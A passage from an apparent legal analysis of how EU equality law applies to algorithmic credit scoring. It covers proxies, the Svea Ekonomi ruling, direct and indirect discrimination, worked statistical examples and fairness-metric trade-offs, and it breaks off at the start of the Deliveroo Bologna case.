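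Some of these groups overlap with a protected ground. In another of their examples, 90 per cent of the people who drive a particular model of car, live in a particular postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. A company that wanted to exclude dark-skinned people could use this combination to hide what it was doing. Overlap can also disadvantage a protected group without any such plan. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an American tutoring company, Princeton Review, whose prices varied by neighbourhood, so people in areas with many residents of Asian descent paid more. The prohibition of indirect discrimination is designed for effects like these, and the claimant's main difficulty is proof.

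Other groups have no such overlap. If letters in flat numbers are unrelated to ethnic origin or sex, the Dutch driver, like the Android users, has no claim under the directives, even if the insurer's statistics are wrong.

Income is a more important case than flat numbers, and none of the equality directives protects people on that ground. One American online shop charged rural customers more than city dwellers, apparently because the rural customers lived far from its competitors. Rural Americans are poorer on average, so poorer people tended to pay more. A lender needs to consider income, but the shop had no comparable need to charge poorer areas more.

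### Closed, open and mixed lists

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius ask whether a different kind of list would deal better with such groups. They compare closed, open and hybrid systems on matters such as legal certainty, combinations of grounds and how easily companies can avoid the rules. The choice also applies to exemptions, since a law can list the permitted justifications or leave them open.

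A closed list of grounds provides certainty, because a bank's lawyers can check a model against a handful of grounds before anyone uses it. It also lets the elected legislature decide which distinctions are serious enough to prohibit, and naming ethnic origin or disability in a statute has symbolic value. But a closed list is easy to avoid, because a company can switch to an unlisted variable that has much the same effect. It also becomes outdated, as the grounds in the two directives from 2000 reflect what governments could agree on then.

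An open list of grounds would let the Dutch driver challenge the flat-number surcharge directly. It would also let an older woman complain of discrimination based on the combination of age and sex. The objection is that a credit model works by distinguishing between people, so every input would become a possible ground of complaint. Judges would have to decide which distinctions matter, with little guidance from the legislature, and lenders would find it hard to predict the outcome.

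The European Convention on Human Rights has an open list of protected grounds, and its case law shows how courts can manage one. The European Court of Human Rights demands very weighty reasons for differences based on ethnic origin or sex and usually accepts weaker ones for other distinctions. But it hears cases against states, while an ordinary civil court would have to apply a similar sliding scale to thousands of private contracts.

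A mixed system is meant to keep some of the certainty. It might list the main grounds and let courts add others that resemble them, or combine a wider list with a general defence of justification. The first version would probably not help people who get a lower score from a model because of their browser, since browser choice has little in common with ethnic origin or disability. The second would help them more, because the company would have to explain why browser choice matters, though it could keep using the variable if the explanation was good enough. An insurer that used flat numbers would win if it had sound data, but not if it had relied on a chance pattern.

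The second version seems the best fit for models, but a longer list of grounds would achieve little by itself, because the driver also has to know that the letter in her address raised her premium. The European Commission notes that people in a personalised online environment may not realise that they are experiencing discrimination. This is more likely when they have never heard of the group in question.

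### The horizontal equal treatment directive

On 2 July 2008, the Commission proposed a directive against discrimination on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation in social protection, education, and goods and services. The proposal would fill twelve of the empty cells in the table and has been on the Council's agenda since then. Lawyers call it the horizontal directive because it would apply across all these areas.

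The proposal would treat the new grounds somewhat differently from ethnic origin. In financial services, the 2008 text let member states permit proportionate differences in treatment based on age or disability where that characteristic was a key factor in assessing risk and accurate data supported the difference. A lender might therefore still be able to use age in a scoring model if it had such data.

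The proposal falls under Article 19 TFEU, so every government has to agree. Almost every presidency has put it on the agenda, according to the Council of the EU's November 2025 progress report, *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment*. Agence Europe's *Member States are counting on Hungarian Presidency of EU Council* reports that the Belgian presidency had the support of 24 member states by June 2024.

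In February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Nine member states asked it to reconsider at a ministerial meeting later that month, and thirteen did so in March, according to a June 2025 progress report by the Council of the EU. In July the Commission decided to keep the proposal, explaining that the Parliament and a large majority of member states supported it (Iraola Iribarren and Soler, 2025, *Commission has change of heart on anti-discrimination directive*). In a letter to twelve ministers that December, Commissioner Hadja Lahbib confirmed the decision and noted that the directive was a priority file for 2026.

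Despite the change of mind, the directive still lacked unanimity on 1 December 2025. Germany, Italy and the Czech Republic were blocking it, according to Agence Europe's *Persistent deadlock in EU Council on proposed ‘anti-discrimination’ directive*. The Council of the EU sets out the remaining objections without naming the governments that raised them. One delegation wanted to remove social protection and education from the directive. Others worried about the cost of adapting services for disabled people, or about the powers of regional governments. Supporters replied that a United Nations convention already requires such adaptations and that their own estimates of the cost were low.

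None of these specific objections concerns lending, so a directive limited to goods and services might meet less resistance. But it would leave out much of what the supporters want, and several delegations had reservations about narrowing the text further.

The proposed directive has moved little in 2026. The Cypriot presidency updated ministers on it on 29 June under "other business", according to the Council of the EU's *Employment, Social Policy, Health and Consumer Affairs Council (Social policy)* (2026). Ireland, which holds the presidency until the end of December, made an agreement one of its aims, as EPR's *Irish Presidency to Promote Employment of Persons with Disabilities* notes. In October ministers adopted conclusions on equality that also cover age, disability and LGBTI people, but these are not legislation. In early December the proposal still lacked unanimous support.

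Supporters of the proposed equal treatment directive could try to go ahead without the three member states that oppose it. On 4 December 2026 the Council formally registered that it lacked unanimity on another proposal, about the recognition of parenthood. According to the Council of the EU's *Recognition of parenthood* (2026), this opens the way for a group of member states to move towards enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets at least nine states adopt EU rules that bind only them. If the directive's supporters did the same and Germany, Italy and the Czech Republic stayed out, the equality directives would still not prevent banks in those three countries from refusing a loan because of an applicant's age or religion.

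## Direct discrimination by a model

A woman has a strong claim if her bank's model gives her a lower score than a man with the same finances because she is a woman. Her claim is much harder to make if the model has no input for sex but lowers her score for something more common among women, such as part-time work.

### The elements of direct discrimination

The four equality directives define direct discrimination in nearly the same words. In the version the CJEU quotes in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), it occurs when someone is treated worse because of racial or ethnic origin than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation.

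Less favourable treatment can range from a smaller pension to being refused entry to a restaurant. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) expect that with algorithms it will usually be a worse score and its consequences. A borrower charged a higher interest rate can therefore complain even if the loan is granted.

The words "would be" allow a comparison with an imaginary person. A court judging a loan officer has to guess how the officer would have treated a man with the same finances. Anyone with access to a model can change the entry for sex, leave everything else the same and run the model again. Defendants sometimes argue that the two people are not comparable, as the Council did without success in *Test-Achats*. In *CHEZ*, which concerned electricity meters, the CJEU treated all of a distributor's customers in one town as comparable, whichever district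 they lived in.

The protected ground must be a reason for the treatment, though it need not be the only or even the main one. Weerts and colleagues conclude from the case law that it must have had a significant influence, and that being part of the background is not enough. In their example, a women-only gym dismisses an employee for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She had access to the room because she is a woman, but the gym dismissed her because of the theft.

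Direct discrimination does not require intent. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch youth training centre turned down Elisabeth Dekker, the candidate its selection committee thought best, because she was pregnant and its insurer would not reimburse the cost of her leave. The CJEU held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy. Neither the centre's financial reason nor the absence of male candidates changed the outcome.

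Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, notes that the directives do not specify who must carry out the discrimination, so a claimant need not identify a prejudiced employee or programmer. Suppose a firm's paper procedure deducts five points from anyone who attended a girls' school. The firm is liable regardless of what the clerk who adds up the points is thinking, and Kelly-Lyth sees no reason to treat software differently.

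Direct discrimination has no general defence of justification, only specific exceptions. An employer can rely on a genuine occupational requirement, and Directive 2000/78 lets member states permit some proportionate differences based on age. Directive 2004/113 allows services mainly for one sex, such as a women's refuge, where a legitimate aim justifies this. None of these exceptions covers a lender that uses sex because it predicts default. A bank that could justify its model if a court classified the discrimination as indirect therefore loses if the court classifies it as direct.

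### The Svea Ekonomi case

In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties living in a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit. The finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. When he asked why, the company first replied that it did not have to give reasons, then said it had relied on a statistical score from an outside service, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*.

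The man had no record of missed payments, and the company had not asked about his income. The scoring system used population statistics to calculate the percentage of people in a given group with a poor credit record, and awarded points accordingly. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated the case for more than a year, could not get the two sides to agree, and took it to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal prohibited the practice in decision 216/2017, dated 21 March 2018 according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) sets out the tribunal's reasoning on each factor. The last column of the table shows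 which equality directive could have applied.

| Factor | Effect on the score | The tribunal's view | Directive for lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men got fewer points than women | EU law forbids sex as an actuarial factor in financial services | 2004/113 |
| First language | Finnish speakers got fewer points than Swedish speakers | In practice it separates people along ethnic lines | 2000/43, if language helps to show ethnic origin |
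| Age | His relative youth counted against him | Not acceptable here, but possibly relevant when assessing young people | None |
| Place of residence | Rural residents got fewer points than urban ones | The company had not shown that it indicated ability to repay | None |

The company argued that Finnish law allows different treatment for an acceptable objective if the means are proportionate. The tribunal agreed that checking creditworthiness was such an objective. But it held that the lender had to examine the applicant's own payment history, income and assets, and could not rely solely on how other people with similar characteristics had behaved.

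*Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, calls the result direct multiple discrimination. It was direct because the system took the man's characteristics as inputs and deducted points for them, and multiple because several of them counted against him. The tribunal gave the company six months to change its practice, under threat of a conditional fine of €100,000. A Svea Ekonomi manager objected that no outside body should set a lender's criteria, and the company announced an appeal but never filed one. In a statement published by Equinet, the Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, said that other lenders apparently used similar scoring.

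The tribunal probably meant that the lender has to give the model facts about the applicant's own finances. Sargeant and Magnusson read the decision in roughly this way and list income, debts, assets and type of employment among the inputs the tribunal would have accepted. Taken literally, the tribunal's reasoning would endanger every credit score, since even a scorecard based on income and late payments predicts one person's conduct from that of others.

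The case is a weaker precedent for other member states than it looks. Only the use of sex as a factor clearly breached an EU equality directive. The findings on age and residence rest on Finland's broader statute. The tribunal also considered a justification that the directives do not permit for direct discrimination based on sex or ethnic origin.

### When a proxy counts as the ground itself

Svea Ekonomi might still have discriminated directly if it had deleted sex from the inputs. The CJEU treats some characteristics as inseparable from a protected ground, so using them is also direct discrimination.

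Pregnancy was such a characteristic in *Dekker*, and marriage was one in *Maruko* (2008). Maruko's registered partner had belonged to a pension scheme for German theatre workers. When the partner died, the scheme refused Maruko a survivor's pension because it paid only spouses, and two men could not then marry in Germany. The CJEU held that the refusal was direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation if German law put registered partners in a situation comparable to that of spouses, and left that question to the German court. Weerts and colleagues infer that a credit model that uses marriage to predict repayment is inherently discriminatory wherever same-sex couples cannot marry. A claimant challenging a loan decision, however, would need to rely on a national statute, because Directive 2000/78 covers only employment.

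In such cases, British courts, whose equality law developed alongside the EU's, find direct discrimination only if everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people into its swimming pool free once they reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 therefore had to pay when women of the same age did not. This was direct sex discrimination, even though the rule made no difference to most men.

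The CJEU is somewhat less strict. It held in *WABE* (2021) that an employer who bans all visible political, philosophical and religious signs does not directly discriminate, because anyone may hold a belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs may be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering, even though a person could also break that ban with a large political badge.

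Weerts and colleagues think most of these results can be explained by asking whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected characteristic. Dekker would not have been pregnant but for her sex, whereas a woman who works part-time might have done so as a man, even if it was less likely. On this reading, direct discrimination needs a deterministic link between the criterion and the characteristic, and a merely statistical link leads to indirect discrimination. They admit that no court has adopted this question as the whole test.

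It is also unclear how closely a criterion must overlap with a protected characteristic. Kelly-Lyth repeats other scholars' question of whether an overlap of 80 or 90 per cent would be enough. The CJEU has never given a figure, and any figure would need a defined measure. Few women are pregnant at any given time, but the Court still held in *Dekker* that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination. The more useful measure is the share of the people disadvantaged by the criterion who belong to the protected group.

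Developers can miss such a link, as data on 48,842 people from the 1994 United States census show. Weerts and colleagues measured how much each variable revealed about sex, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). A person's relationship to the head of the household scored only 0.271, even though almost everyone recorded as a husband was male and almost everyone recorded as a wife was female. The score was low because it averaged across all categories, and others, such as unmarried, revealed much less.

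Inputs can also combine to form a proxy. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year and both sexes afterwards. Neither attendance nor age alone reveals much about a person's sex, but a former pupil old enough to have left before the change must be a man. A model with hundreds of inputs can contain many such combinations, and it is uncertain how complicated a combination the courts would accept as a proxy.

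A model's inputs may also reveal a protected characteristic that has no effect on anyone's result. Software could probably infer skin colour from photographs, for example, but Weerts and colleagues would find direct discrimination only if the model used that information in a way that disadvantaged someone.

### Ethnic origin and neighbourhoods

Unfavourable treatment because of pregnancy is direct sex discrimination, but no comparable single fact settles the question for ethnic origin. In Jyske Finans (2017), Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, applied with his partner for a loan to buy a car. The lender, Jyske Finans, asked him for a copy of his passport or residence permit because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. It did not ask his partner, who was born in Denmark. The company said it was following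 rules against money laundering.

The CJEU found neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination. Country of birth alone was not enough, as the court later confirmed in *Slagelse*, and one cannot presume that each state has only one ethnic origin. The same reasoning weakens another link in the census data, where all 23 people from Laos were in the same racial category. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would treat the country as inseparable from ethnic origin. A lender whose model uses country of birth therefore has a fairly good defence against a claim of direct ethnic discrimination, at least if nothing else points to ethnicity.

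There was more such evidence in *CHEZ*. The electricity company CHEZ normally fixed its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground, but in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, it fixed them at about 6 metres because of tampering and illegal connections (Law & Religion UK, *Discrimination, equal treatment, electricity and collateral damage*, 2015). Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop there, could not easily read hers.

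The CJEU held that CHEZ's practice of raising electricity meters was direct discrimination if the residents' ethnic origin had determined the decision to introduce it, even though some residents were not Roma. The Bulgarian authorities could take into account that CHEZ had raised meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma, that it had raised everyone's meter there, whether or not that person had tampered with it, and that it had attributed most of the tampering to Roma people. According to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed to lower the meters before the national court gave judgment.

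Using postcodes in a credit model resembles the high meters in that the lender marks down careful payers along with their neighbours. But if the model gives a district lower scores only because defaults are more common there, nothing in it is comparable to the remarks CHEZ made about Roma customers. Without evidence that the developers chose the variable because of who lived there, the claim would more naturally be one of indirect discrimination.

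The Danish housing case *Slagelse* (2025) concerned whether the use of more ordinary data can be direct discrimination. Danish law required housing plans for certain deprived areas, and landlords ended some leases under those plans. This requirement applied only where immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants made up more than half of an area's residents. Tenants in Slagelse challenged the termination of their leases, and tenants in Copenhagen challenged the ministry's approval of the plan for their area (EU Law Analysis, 2026).

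According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-417/23* (2025), the share of immigrants appeared to be decisive, since other areas with similar unemployment, crime and income were not subject to the duty. The greater risk of losing one's home and stigmatising labels in the statute or its preparatory documents could both count as less favourable treatment. The preparatory documents could also help show that the criterion was really about ethnic origin. The CJEU's *Opinion of the Advocate General in the case C-417/23* (2025) reports that Tamara Ćapeta found direct discrimination. The judges left that decision to the High Court of Eastern Denmark.

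A lender that used the share of non-Western residents in an area as an input to its model would be in much the same position as Denmark. An applicant could show that only this figure explained the difference in scores between two areas with the same incomes and default rates. After *Slagelse*, a claimant can rely on a broad category such as "non-Western", together with documents that show the intent behind it. The judgment does not overrule *Jyske Finans*, however, and Huskic might well lose again on the same facts.

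### Do models discriminate directly by learning from biased decisions?

Kelly-Lyth, Jeremias Adams-Prassl and Reuben Binns would extend direct discrimination well beyond inseparable proxies. A manager who marks women down because of an unconscious bias discriminates directly. If a firm trains a model on that manager's past assessments, the model may learn to prefer traits more common among men, such as playing certain sports. The three argue that this is the same bias in automated form and that the law should treat it the same way.

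On this argument, the British medical school that trained a program on its own admissions decisions discriminated directly, and could not have defended the program as an efficient way to sort applications. The argument is weaker for credit scoring, because most scoring models learn from repayments. A model trained on a loan officer's past approvals would copy the officer's prejudice. With repayment data, prejudice may still have affected who got a loan or at what rate, but it affects the score less directly.

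Scholars disagree about how broadly to define direct discrimination. Langenbucher writes that even a close correlation between a variable and a protected ground is not enough by itself, and would treat such cases as indirect discrimination. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, offer a general theory in which direct discrimination occurs when the decision-maker regards someone's protected characteristic as a reason in favour of treating them badly. A lender that picks postcodes to keep out an ethnic group does this, but the theory would be hard to apply when a model finds the postcodes by itself, because it is unclear who regards ethnicity as a reason. The theory also does not fit *Dekker* well, because the employer there was worried about money.

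The greatest difficulty for the broad view is setting a limit. Almost all data about people reflect past inequality, so if learning from such data were always direct discrimination, companies could hardly ever justify a neutral criterion. Kelly-Lyth accepts that the boundary is blurred but replies that it always was, because nobody could inspect a manager's reasons as closely as a model's training data. Yet Weerts and colleagues, who include all three proponents of the broad view, leave unconscious bias out of their framework because the case law contains no test they could apply to a machine. A claimant today would be unwise to rely on the broad view alone.

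Langenbucher discusses three hypothetical lenders, one with mixed motives and two that use neutral variables with discriminatory results. Concrete versions of them help to place the line:

- A lender enters sex alongside income and debts. If sex significantly lowers a woman's score, this is direct discrimination, however good the lender's other reasons.
- Another lender leaves out sex but deducts points for receiving maternity benefit. This is very probably direct discrimination too, by the reasoning in *Dekker*.
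- The last lender uses shopping habits and taste in music, which happen to correlate with ethnic origin. On the present case law this is probably indirect discrimination, unless the lender chose the variables for that reason or a combination of them picks out only members of one group.

### Combinations of grounds and association with others

The ruling in *Parris* that two grounds cannot together create a new category of discrimination was no obstacle in the Svea Ekonomi case. Suppose an applicant needs 50 points and would have 60, but loses 6 for being a man and 6 for speaking Finnish, which leaves him with 48. Removing just one deduction would give him 54, enough to qualify, so he can complain of each ground separately.

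*Parris* should not defeat a claim against a model that uses sex and age as inputs and gives lower scores only to older women. An older woman can compare herself with a man of the same age and finances and bring an ordinary sex discrimination claim. The claim in *James v Eastleigh* worked the same way, since the rule there disadvantaged only men in their early sixties. A claim is harder to make when neither sex nor age is an input and the claimant has only group statistics as evidence.

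Xenidis (2021), in *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination*, cites a test of commercial face-recognition software that misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in 20.8 to 34.7 per cent of cases. Error rates were lower for women overall and for darker-skinned people overall, so an audit that examined one ground at a time would have understated the problem. Xenidis suggests that the courts build on the idea of "multiple discrimination", which EU equality legislation already mentions, but the CJEU has not done so.

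Claimants need not have the protected characteristic themselves. Sharon Coleman said her employer treated her worse than other parents because her son was disabled. In *Coleman* (2008), the CJEU held that Directive 2000/78 prohibits direct discrimination against an employee because of her child's disability. *CHEZ* applied the same idea to ethnic origin. The Traveller Law Database's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v. Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia C-83/14* notes that Nikolova was not Roma. A lender that gives an applicant a lower score because of a spouse's or neighbours' ethnic origin could therefore face a claim, whatever the applicant's own ethnic origin.

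In *Bervidi* (2025), the CJEU extended protection by association to indirect discrimination. An Italian station worker had asked for fixed hours to look after her severely disabled son. The court held that the directive protects carers like her from neutral working conditions that disadvantage them because of the help they give, unless the employer can justify those conditions. The employer must also make reasonable adjustments, unless these would impose a disproportionate burden. If scheduling software gives worse shifts to staff who often decline afternoon work, a parent in her position could now challenge it, even though she is not disabled and the software has no information about her son.

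## Indirect discrimination by a model

A bank can keep ethnic origin, and everything inseparable from it, out of its scoring model and still refuse one ethnic group far more often than another. A refused applicant would then have to claim indirect discrimination. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) expect most disputes about automated decisions to concern indirect discrimination.

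Indirect discrimination under the equality directives covers any apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the defendant can objectively justify it. Zuiderveen Borgesius traces the idea to the US Supreme Court's judgment in *Griggs v Duke Power* (1971). The power company required diplomas and test scores that excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven connection with the jobs.

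### The practice and the people compared

*Bilka* (1986) is the classic European case on indirect discrimination. A German department store gave part-time staff a company pension only if they had worked full time for 15 years out of 20. Most part-timers were women. The store defended itself by arguing that women received 81.3 per cent of its pensions although they made up only 72 per cent of its workforce. The CJEU held that if a much lower proportion of women than of men worked full time, the store had to show that its rule had an objective justification unrelated to sex.

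With a scoring model, the neutral practice could be the whole procedure, a single input or the cut-off. A claimant will usually challenge the whole procedure, because she cannot see the inputs.

The statistics have to cover the same population as the practice. Wachter and colleagues describe a case in which the CJEU rejected figures on part-time work in Berlin because the disputed rule applied throughout Germany. For a bank's model, the natural comparison is among the people who applied to that bank. This comparison leaves out anyone who didn't apply because they expected a refusal.

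In claims about ethnic origin, the CJEU has also asked exactly who is disadvantaged. In *Maniero* (2018), the claimant could not get a German scholarship because he had not passed Germany's first state law examination. The court asked for a "specific concrete comparison" and found nothing to show that the requirement affected one ethnic group more than others.

In *CHEZ*, the case about the high electricity meters, the CJEU explained that a practice causes "particular disadvantage" if it disadvantages people of a certain ethnic origin in particular. The inequality need not be serious or obvious.

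### A worked example

Suppose a bank receives 8,000 loan applications from group A and 2,000 from group B, an ethnic minority. Its model uses income and many other inputs, but not ethnic origin.

| Applicants | Number | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low income | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 40% |
| A, high income | 6,000 | 4,800 | 1,200 | 80% |
| **A, all** | 8,000 | 5,600 | 2,400 | 70% |
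| B, low income | 1,200 | 360 | 840 | 30% |
| B, high income | 800 | 600 | 200 | 75% |
| **B, all** | 2,000 | 960 | 1,040 | 48% |

The approval rates differ by 22 percentage points, partly because 60 per cent of B's applicants have low incomes, compared with 25 per cent of A's. If group A had the same mix of incomes as group B but kept its own approval rate for each income level, its overall rate would be 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 80 = 56 per cent. Income therefore accounts for 14 of the 22 points, and 8 remain.

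Those 8 points arise because the model scores people with similar incomes differently. The figure depends on the method of calculation. Giving B the incomes of A instead raises B's rate to 63.75 per cent and leaves a gap of 6.25 points. Both calculations are correct, and a bank's expert would presumably prefer the second because it leaves a smaller gap.

Wachter and colleagues propose a different measure, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people who were refused, D, with its share of those who were approved, A. If D is larger than A, there is demographic disparity. One then repeats the comparison among people who share some attribute R, such as a low income, to see whether D<sub>R</sub> is larger than A<sub>R</sub>.

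| | B's share of the refused | B's share of the approved |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 30.2% | 14.6% |
| Low income | 41.2% | 31.0% |
| High income | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Average of the two bands, weighted by size | 22.9% | 17.5% |

Holding income constant reduces the disparity from 15.6 points to 5.4. The disparity is much larger among people with low incomes, so an investigator should look there first.

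Many judgments on sex discrimination have used a cruder comparison, which Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance. It treats a practice as suspect only if the protected group makes up most of the people it disadvantages. This works reasonably well for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. In the example, B makes up only 30.2 per cent of the refused. If the bank refused all 2,000 applicants from group B, they would still be only 45 per cent, because the bank also refuses 2,400 people from group A. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a ban on beards at work. Far more non-Sikhs than Sikhs have beards in Britain, so Sikhs would be only about 2 per cent of the men affected.

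### Why there is no numerical threshold

American agencies use a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate suggests discrimination. In the example, B's approval rate is 69 per cent of A's, so the model fails this test. It also fails among applicants with low incomes, where the ratio is 75 per cent, but passes among those with high incomes, where it is 94 per cent.

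The CJEU has never adopted such a rule. Its judgments use phrases like "considerably more" women or a "far greater number", and the percentages vary between cases. Women made up 87 to 89 per cent of the affected part-time workers in several successful cases, and 80 per cent was enough in *Elbal Moreno* (2012). An advocate general once thought that 60 per cent would probably be too little.

*Seymour-Smith* (1999) shows how far judges can differ over the same numbers. British employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, a condition that 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met. The CJEU said the best approach was to compare the proportions of each sex who could and could not meet the condition. It doubted that this gap was large enough to indicate indirect discrimination, but added that a smaller gap might suffice if it persisted for a long time. When the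 case returned to Britain, a majority in the House of Lords found that the gap had persisted and was large enough, but held that the government had justified the rule.

There are good reasons for this vagueness. The directives cover areas from pensions to housing, and a gap that matters little for a shop discount may matter much more for a mortgage. A gap in a small firm's figures can arise by chance, while a bank with a million applicants can find a gap that is certainly not due to chance but is too small to affect many people. Often no statistics exist, especially on ethnic origin or sexual orientation, so a fixed threshold would defeat claims that common sense supports. In *Schnorbus* (2000), the CJEU found without statistics that a preference for people who had done compulsory military service disadvantaged women, since only men had to serve.

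Common sense is less useful for assessing a model with hundreds of inputs, because nobody can tell by looking at it whom it disadvantages. Wachter and colleagues therefore want standard statistics but no standard threshold, so that developers do not end up deciding in code how much inequality is lawful. A bank then has no safe figure to aim for. A gap of 22 points in access to credit would very probably be enough for a court to find disadvantage, but a gap of 8 points is close to the one judges disagreed about in *Seymour-Smith*.

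### Which variables to hold constant

The best-known example of a disparity that disappears on closer inspection comes from the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 per cent of the women. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Wachter and colleagues reanalyse figures for six departments, where women were 46 per cent of those rejected and 32 per cent of those admitted. After adjustment for department, those shares were 40 and 42 per cent.

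The bank in the example could try the same with length of credit history. Suppose that it approves 60 per cent of low-income applicants with a long history and 20 per cent of those with a short one, regardless of group. If half of A's low-income applicants have a long history but only a quarter of B's do, the approval rates are 40 and 30 per cent, as in the table. Suppose also that the rates in the high-income band are 90 per cent for a long history and 50 per cent for a short one, and that 75 per cent of A's applicants there and 62.5 per cent of B's have a long history. The approval rates are then 80 and 75 per cent. Once income and credit history are both held constant, the remaining 8-point difference disappears.

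Whether this answers the claim against the bank depends on why group B's credit histories are shorter. If many members of group B arrived in the country recently, or if banks used to turn them away, credit history reflects the disadvantage that the claimant is complaining about. Holding it constant hides the disparity without removing it. The same objection applies to income if employers discriminate against group B. At the extreme, if a model does not use ethnic origin as an input, holding all its inputs constant will always show that it treats the groups alike, because two people with the same inputs get the same score.

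Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of variables to the courts. A court could sensibly start with the whole 22-point gap and treat income and credit history as part of the bank's justification. The bank would then have to show that each variable is relevant and necessary. If the court instead adjusts for income and credit history at the outset, the claimant may lose before the bank has had to justify using them.

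### Why fairness measures conflict

A bank may point out that its model satisfies one of three fairness measures that engineers use: equal approval rates, equal error rates, or scores that mean the same thing in every group. A lender usually can't satisfy all three at once, and a separate example shows why.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 20 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second would default. A model sorts the applicants into a good class, in which 10 per cent would default, and a bad class, in which 50 per cent would. These risks are the same for both groups. Given the overall default rates, the bad class must contain 250 people from the first group and 500 from the second, and the lender refuses them all.

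Half of those refused in each group would have repaid. That is 125 of the 800 people who would repay in the first group (15.6 per cent) and 250 of the 700 in the second (35.7 per cent). A reliable borrower from the second group is more than twice as likely to be refused, even though the scores are equally accurate for both groups.

The arithmetic does not depend on these particular numbers. Let p be a group's default rate, v the share of refused applicants who would default, and t the share of all defaulters whom the lender refuses. The share of good borrowers whom it wrongly refuses is

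p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If v and t are the same in both groups but p differs, the result must differ too, unless the model never refuses a good borrower.

The lender could equalise the error rates by accepting about 280 of the 500 people in the second group's bad class. But it would then be refusing people from the first group with the same predicted risk solely because of their ethnic origin. That is direct discrimination unless an exception for positive action applies.

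EU courts have mostly compared outcomes, and the closest fairness measure to this is equal approval rates. Comparing outcomes also suits lending because nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, trained models on three well-known datasets on reoffending, income and law students, with a constraint that pushed the models towards equal outcomes. The method performed differently on each dataset, and they conclude that whether a result is legally fair depends on the case and its justification. A bank that satisfies a fairness measure has useful evidence, but this alone does not meet the legal test.

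### Is an accurate model justified?

Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim for a lender, as the Finnish tribunal accepted in the Svea Ekonomi case. Under *Bilka*, the means it uses must also meet a real need of the business and be suitable and necessary for achieving that aim.

Accuracy helps to show that a model is suitable only if the model predicts the right thing. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, a model could predict lateness very well and still rank them too low, even if they do the job better than others. A lender that predicts default on overpriced loans has a similar problem.

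Accuracy does not show that a model is necessary. In *CHEZ*, the CJEU held that the electricity company could justify the high meters only if no less restrictive measure would achieve its aims and the harm to the residents was not disproportionate to those aims. A bank should therefore expect questions about the alternatives it considered.

Suppose the bank in the worked example tests a second model without data on shopping habits. This model approves 100 more people from group B and 100 fewer from group A, so the total stays at 6,560. The gap in approval rates falls from 22 points to just under 16. Defaults among approved borrowers rise from 4.0 to 4.1 per cent, or about seven extra bad loans. The bank would find it hard to argue that it needs the shopping data. If defaults rose to 6 per cent instead, there would be about 130 extra bad loans, and its defence would be much stronger.

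Alternative models that predict about equally well are probably common. Poretschkin's two differently built scorecards, for instance, ranked borrowers about equally well. When such alternatives exist, a bank cannot plausibly call the model with the largest disparity necessary. Choosing among them also seems safer than correcting individual scores by ethnic origin, because it applies the same rule to every applicant.

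It is less clear how hard a bank must look for a better model. Its lawyers may say that none existed when nobody had searched for one. The bank has to prove necessity, so it ought to lose if it cannot produce any tests. But the CJEU has not yet decided a case about a scoring model, and a national judge might accept an industry-standard method without asking for more.

### Deliveroo in Bologna

An Italian court applied the test to a ranking system in a judgment of 31 December 2020. Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their shifts on an app. Those with the best scores could book from 11 a.m. on Mondays, while others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when fewer good shifts were left. The score depended on how often riders worked at peak times and how reliable they were. Riders lost reliability points if they missed a booked shift without cancelling at least 24 hours in advance.

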